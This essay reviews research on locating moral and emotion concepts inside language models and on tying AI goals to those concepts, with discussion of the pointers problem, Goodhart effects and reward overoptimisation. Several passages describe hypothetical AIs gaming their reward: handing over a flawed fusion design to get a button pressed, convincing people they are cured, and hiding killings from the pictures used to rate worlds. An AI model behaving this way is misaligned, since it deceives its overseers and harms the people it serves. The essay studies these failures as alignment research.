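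Almost all of these texts are in English. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open models the same moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The verdicts differed considerably between languages, while the moral abstractions behind them stayed largely the same. The models generally did best in English, even when the reference judgements came from Chinese sources. This evidence comes from the models' outputs and training data, so it doesn't show whether the same directions are active in each language. But it suggests that a model could share one category of care across languages and still apply it differently. A value attached to that category would then have different effects in Hindi and in English.

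### Feeling good and doing well

The best evidence that models learn evaluative structure nobody specified comes from research on emotion concepts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

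They then looked for the axes along which these 171 directions vary most. The main axis ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, position on this axis correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people rated the emotion. Position on a second axis correlated at 0.66 with how intense they rated it. Nobody specified these axes in advance, though people did supply the emotion words. Sofroniew's team doesn't find these results surprising and expects that a much simpler model of word meanings would show something similar.

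The directions also respond to more than vocabulary. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more, and only the dose varies. When it rises from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the direction for "terrified" becomes more active in the later layers.

These directions influence what the model says it prefers. The researchers had it choose between pairs of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win 77% of them with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

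These findings don't make pleasantness a moral category, since revenge can be pleasant and an apology can be painful. A second evaluative direction is even easier to mistake for goodness. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) had Qwen3-8B read 300 conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and gets +1 or −1 for each attempt. They subtracted the model's activations just before the assistant satisfied the rule from those just after. The resulting direction tracks whether things are going well. Pushing the model along this direction made it less likely to correct itself on mathematics problems, and pushing it the other way made it backtrack more.

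Jiang and colleagues then trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word scored highest among the options in 21% of trials before this training, which is close to chance, and in 36% afterwards. So this direction partly follows whatever training has rewarded. Someone who searched for "good" using examples of praised and criticised behaviour might find this direction instead of a moral one, and the two would differ in cases where people had rewarded the wrong thing.

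### Four conditions for attaching a value

There is fairly good evidence for the first condition, that the category is present. Models carry information about all of the foundations, though the modest gaps on Reddit posts show that the signal is much weaker outside purpose-written sentences. Some of that signal may come from vocabulary. Reblitz-Richardson's probes already classified 94–100% of held-out sentences correctly at the first layer of the smallest model, where the network has done little to combine words into a meaning. A counterpart of the Tylenol test, in which changing one detail turns a harmless act into a harmful one, would help check this.

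A researcher can reliably find a direction for a foundation such as care, but the direction depends heavily on the examples, which makes the category itself harder to locate. Within one dataset, the directions are stable from the middle layers on. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs, the new directions had cosines of about 0.8 or more with the originals. Between the two datasets, the cosines for the same foundation were only 0.07 to 0.21. That similarity is far more than chance in a space with 4,096 dimensions, but some of it could come from the component that all moral directions share.

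SAE features don't solve this. Yu's team took the ten features closest to each foundation's direction in several layers of four models, had a language model describe them, and had people check the descriptions. Some features fit their foundation. In Llama-3.1-8B, one care feature responds to graphic accounts of suffering and another to efforts to prevent misconduct such as child abuse. But the features listed under authority include one for polite, expert-sounding answers and one for job titles such as "assistant professor". These involve authority in some sense, but not the respect for legitimate leaders and traditions that the theory describes. In ontology-matching terms, they overlap with the human category but aren't equivalent to it. The team couldn't confidently assign any feature to loyalty, which it attributes to a small sample of documents.

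Agreement with human judgement on new cases has the weakest support. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes for five approaches to ethics, including duty, virtue and justice, on six models. In Llama-3.3-70B the virtue probe was right about 95% of the time. Probes transferred unevenly between approaches, with a duty probe scoring 67% on virtue and a commonsense morality probe scoring 51% on justice. The researchers took this as a sign that the model keeps the approaches apart. When they later reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' predictions on the two versions correlated only weakly, because the probes had partly learned each dataset's phrasing. Differences in phrasing between datasets would also make transfer uneven, so the uneven transfer is poor evidence for separate ethical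 categories.

Reblitz-Richardson's directions worked better on a new kind of text. Given a dilemma and its neutral counterpart, they scored the dilemma higher more than 95% of the time. But the probes for authority and loyalty did little better than chance when they used the cut-offs learned from simple sentences. A monitor usually scores a text without a neutral counterpart to compare it with, so it needs a reliable cut-off.

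A more basic limitation of both studies of moral foundations is that their labels record what a text is about. A Reddit post can get the label "care" whether it describes cruelty or kindness, and whether or not the writer is right. The researchers also kept only posts with a single, confident label, which removes many of the cases people would argue over. Someone who wants a system to avoid cruelty needs a category that separates cruel acts from kind ones, including in disputed cases, and neither study tested for that.

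Yu's steering experiments changed the models' answers consistently, but the effects were moderate. The team added each foundation's direction at up to 20% of the typical length of the activations, then scored the model's answers to a questionnaire on that foundation. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose or fell in proportion to the amount added. In Llama-3.1-8B, the slopes imply that the largest amount moved the score by about 0.08 points on a five-point scale in the base model and 0.28 in the assistant. With these directions, accuracy on a general knowledge test never fell by more than 2.25 percentage points. Steering with SAE features usually changed the answers more, but it lowered the Llama assistant's score on the knowledge test by about 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary directions.

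The 68 out of 70 result is less impressive than it sounds, because a random direction might often pass the same test. A small push in any direction usually changes a network's output roughly in proportion to the push's size, and the team could choose among all of a model's layers for one where the score moved the right way. They also scored only the matching foundation, so the result doesn't show whether pushing along the care direction also changes answers about loyalty. When Xu and colleagues steered with their probes' directions, the model became more likely to pick option A or option B, but its ethical judgements did not get more accurate. Reblitz-Richardson reports some effects of removing and adding foundation directions but doesn't compare them with the effects of random directions, and the largest effects appeared at strengths far outside the normal range.

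The emotion experiment is more convincing because it compared many directions. Across 35 emotions, the more active an emotion's direction was on activities the model preferred, the more steering with it tended to raise a preference (a correlation of 0.85). So Sofroniew and colleagues could predict from the activations alone which directions would raise or lower a preference, and by roughly how much. Nobody has yet shown this for care, fairness or cruelty.

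## Can a goal be tied to a concept once it has been found?

If researchers found a direction for cruelty that passed the same tests as the emotion directions, they could train a system to keep its cruelty score low. But people who oppose cruelty care about what happens to victims, including those they will never hear about, and the score is only evidence of what happens to them.

Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. *The Pointers Problem* starts from the observation that people value things they infer, such as trees and other people's happiness, and not the light that reaches their eyes. These things are latent variables in a person's model of the world, and people care about the actual values of these variables. Someone who hopes that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is happy wants more than reassurance, and may never find out whether the friend is happy. To help, an AI would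 need to know what in its own model corresponds to the friend's happiness. An AI that adopts the person's model inherits the person's mistakes, but its own, better model may not contain the variable the person cares about, as in Wentworth's extreme example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy.

One reader replied that an advanced AI will understand English, so it must have variables that match what people mean. Wentworth answered that designers still have to make those variables the AI's goal. Suppose they train an AI to maximise how often an operator presses a button, and the operator promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may know exactly what the operator wants and still provide a design with flaws that the operator won't notice until after pressing the button.

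In a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) gives a more realistic example than ghosts. People talk about depression as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI that models each problem separately might have no variable for depression. It could treat people's depression poorly by using their cruder model or, worse, convince them that they were cured. Wentworth would look for the most faithful translation between people's model and the AI's. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that people might not want the best one available.

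He suggests that an AI should use models that, by people's own standards, track what they care about. Patients can trust an expert psychiatrist's estimate of how depressed they are more than their own. The AI's estimates should therefore match the truth as people conceive of it, rather than people's own estimates, which the AI could match by fooling them. This seems a better target than translation, but people would need good evidence about the AI's model before trusting it this way.

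### Choosing the highest score

A category can match human judgement on ordinary cases and still be a bad target. IBM once paid programmers for each line of code they wrote, which made the number of lines a worse measure of their work. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* applies the same idea to AI. A system that searches for high scores on an imperfect measure of what people value will tend to find cases where the measure overstates the value.

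In this example, a system picks the highest-scoring plan from a list. The plans' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one version, each score is the true value plus an independent random error of the same typical size. In the other, the scores are exact except for one plan in 1,000, which gets its results by torture. The system's feature for harm means "harm, except torture", so the system gives such a plan a score of 6, although the plan's true value is −10. The table shows the averages for the winning plan.

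| Plans on the list | Score, random errors | True value, random errors | Score, torture missed | True value, torture missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.0 | −5.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 6.0 | −10.0 |

With random errors, half of the winning plan's score is error, but longer lists still lead to better plans. When the system misses torture, the winning plan's true value peaks at about 1.7 with 30 to 40 plans and then collapses, because a long list almost certainly includes a torture plan. Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem, since a random sample of 500 plans has a 61% chance of containing no torture plan.

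In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect of random errors "regressional". They use "extremal" for cases where selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, as it does here with torture. Some inaccuracies are harmless. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, if every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking and the choice stay the same. Errors are dangerous when they favour the options the system is searching for.

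### Evidence from trained models

Recent experiments show the same pattern in language models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning to do well on a rubric. On medical questions unlike those in training, the proxy score and a separate score representing true quality rose together at first. The true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy climbed to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

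More human judgements help reward models, but only slowly. Reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, made by a large model in place of people, and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The largest improvement that each reward model could achieve grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

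They also proved an upper limit on the improvement, assuming that the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed. If every compared answer is relevant to the question, the average gain is at most 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. So 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%, however hard the system optimises. For the smallest reward models, the experiments couldn't distinguish this law from logarithmic growth, which is also slow.

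*Whether or Where?* (2026) focuses on whether a reward model's scores are reliable among the top-scoring candidates, since the system will choose one of those. The model's overall accuracy may therefore be the wrong thing to measure.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire came closest to testing whether a goal can be tied to a concept found inside a model. They trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemma-3-12B to recognise false claims and to judge how well the model corrected them. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used web searches to label the probes' training examples. The researchers then trained Gemma to write corrections that the probes rated highly.

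The full system produced 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from Gemma making fewer false claims to begin with. Another 13 came from fixing or retracting claims, and 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of its text more accurate.

During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. After 360 steps of training, the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 32 corrections. The probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, so they could still rank corrections after Gemma had been trained against them. Prasad and colleagues say that further training might change this. Gemini also graded the results, so any consistent mistakes it made would have affected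 both the labels and the evaluation, although the researchers checked many cases by hand. The result is encouraging for a concept like factual accuracy, where a grader can look up the answer, which isn't possible for a concept like cruelty.

The best direction for detecting a concept is usually not the best one for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a continuous range of directions while holding side effects fixed. The best directions for detecting and steering differed in all six combinations of model and concept at the main layer. When the comparison covered more layers, they differed in 59 of 60 combinations for truthfulness and sentiment.

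Steering vectors and probes also carry over to a new model differently. Suppose the new model's activations are the same as the old one's, except that the first number is ten times larger. A steering vector (1, 1) must become (10, 1) to produce the same change, while a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same reading. Directions that were identical in the old model are now 79 degrees apart, so designers who replace a model can't just find the old "cruelty" direction and use it for both steering and probing.

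### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Even a perfect translation of a goal into a new model can leave open what the goal should cover. Before the diamond-making agent learns about neutrons, it treats all carbon atoms as identical. Afterwards, it can distinguish carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two extra neutrons. Arbital asks whether carbon-14 should count. The answer matters because carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen. After 5,730 years, half the atoms in a pure carbon-14 diamond would have decayed. The goal counts only carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so only about 3% of the original atoms would still count, because an atom and its four neighbours must all have survived.

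Kripke and Putnam's account of natural kinds implies that carbon-14 was always carbon, because it has six protons. They may be right about what the word means, but that doesn't tell us whether the programmers would want a diamond whose atoms decay into nitrogen, which they had never had a reason to consider.

The question is harder for "person". People are used to caring about whole human minds, but minds have parts, and chimpanzees have some of them. According to Arbital, chimpanzees have a brain similar to ours with a smaller frontal cortex, and they can plan and feel empathy but lack recursive language. Even if nobody disputes these facts, anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities has to decide whether the word includes chimpanzees, and so how much they matter. This is why Yudkowsky thinks redrawing such a boundary is itself a value judgement.

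He doesn't claim that every part of the task involves values. If carbon had only one isotope, an agent would still need a method for connecting "carbon" to nuclei with six protons, and researchers could work on that method separately. De Blanc's maps between models are an attempt at one. But no method that compares only the structure of the two models can supply a judgement that people have not yet made.

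### Extending a category from a few labels

A LessWrong post on the implications of automated ontology identification turns this into a more general argument. It considers a method that learns to answer a question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", from labels on a limited set of easy cases. The method can use the internal computations of a model that predicts what will happen. It has to meet two conditions:

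- Safety: it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no".
- Generalisation: it answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

If such a method exists, one can apply it repeatedly. Every "yes" outside the easy set is certain to be correct, so one can add it to the labels for the next round, which may use a different predictive model. As long as each round has a predictive model that contains the computations it needs, the process won't stop until it has covered every case.

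The paper doesn't prove that the method would get that far. Each round could add less than the one before. If the cases lay along a line and the rounds extended the boundary by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, the total would never exceed 1. But the paper calls it strange that labels for a few easy cases could determine the answers to all the others. Some of those cases would call for a decision about how to extend the concept, as carbon-14 does, and the right decision depends on what people value, which the labels contained no information about. A method would seem to need that information to stop at the right point, too.

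In their example, a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its mirrored molecules can't digest any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond would be harmless. They argue that a system would need to know what people want from dogs and diamonds to see that the mirrored dog shouldn't count as "healthy" but the mirrored diamond can still count as "in the vault".

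One objection in the comments is that the true boundary does not need to cover every case. A system could classify the clear cases and call the rest ambiguous. A planner could then look for plans that clearly keep the diamond safe, without deciding whether a diamond taken apart and rebuilt is still the same diamond. Likewise, people can make sure nobody is burning in a volcano without classifying every possible arrangement of molecules as a person or not.

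Another commenter noticed that the argument begins with questions that have objective answers and ends with cases where the question's meaning is unclear. The assumption that a suitable predictive model always exists is much stronger when it must also cover those cases, so its strange conclusion is less surprising.

These objections seem to refute the claim that safe extension is impossible, but the system still has to recognise which cases are ambiguous. The chimpanzee is better evidence than the mirrored dog that recognising them requires knowledge of human values. A model that understands biology could predict that the dog will starve, and nearly everyone would agree that this matters. In the chimpanzee's case, people can know all the facts and still disagree.

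A less demanding safety condition may not be enough for a planner. Suppose one plan in a million gets a wrong "yes" from the system, and one in ten million protects the diamond. A planner that picks at random from the plans marked "yes" would choose a bad one about ten times out of eleven.

### Three practical responses

Arbital recommends that an agent ask its programmers about ambiguous cases instead of pursuing an average of the possible meanings. This works for carbon-14, where the programmers can decide whether it counts. But the agent also needs a concept of "programmer", and the original problem returns if it thinks of programmers as things made of carbon atoms and then finds only quantum fields. The commenter who thought the diamond example was misleading expected this to be easy to avoid, because whatever process taught the agent what a programmer is could also update the concept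 when the agent's model of physics changes.

A more serious difficulty is that people can judge only what they see. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They give low rankings to worlds with mass graves in the news but don't notice killings that no picture shows, so the AI learns to prefer killings that stay out of the news. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback does slow overoptimisation, but with diminishing gains.

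Another response is to stay close to known good examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* considers an AI that has to make a burrito. An AI shown a burrito poisoned with botulinum may not learn to avoid ricin, and one shown both poisons may not learn to avoid radioactive iodine. Since designers can't list every poison, they can instead show the AI many safe burritos and have it make one like those. The AI would have to compare the burritos themselves, since a poisoned one can look the same as a safe one in a photograph.

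This approach rules out some good plans because they are unusual, and it depends on how the system measures similarity. A mirror image preserves the distance between every pair of atoms, so a system that compared only those distances would treat the mirrored dog as identical to the original.

Designers can also keep several concepts that fit the labels equally well. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast episode, illustrates this by extending "mass" to a world that obeys special relativity. Before relativity, physicists could define mass as a fixed property of an object or as its momentum divided by its velocity. These differ by less than one part in a trillion for an airliner, but by 25% for an object moving at 60% of the speed of light. A system that kept both definitions would detect when they began to disagree and could then ask people which one they meant.

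The same idea can protect against errors in a detector. If the system in the table used two harm detectors that each independently missed one plan in 1,000, and ranked plans by the lower score, both would miss only about one plan in a million. A list of 10,000 plans would then have about a 1% chance of including a plan that both missed. But if both detectors missed torture, as two sparse autoencoders might, the second would add no protection against it.

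A system that keeps several candidate concepts can tell when to ask for clarification, and it can act cautiously until someone answers. But the cautious choice depends on the goal. If the goal is to avoid killing people, it is safer to treat a chimpanzee as a person. Chimpanzees are better left out if the goal is to increase the number of happy people, because the system might otherwise breed them to meet that goal.
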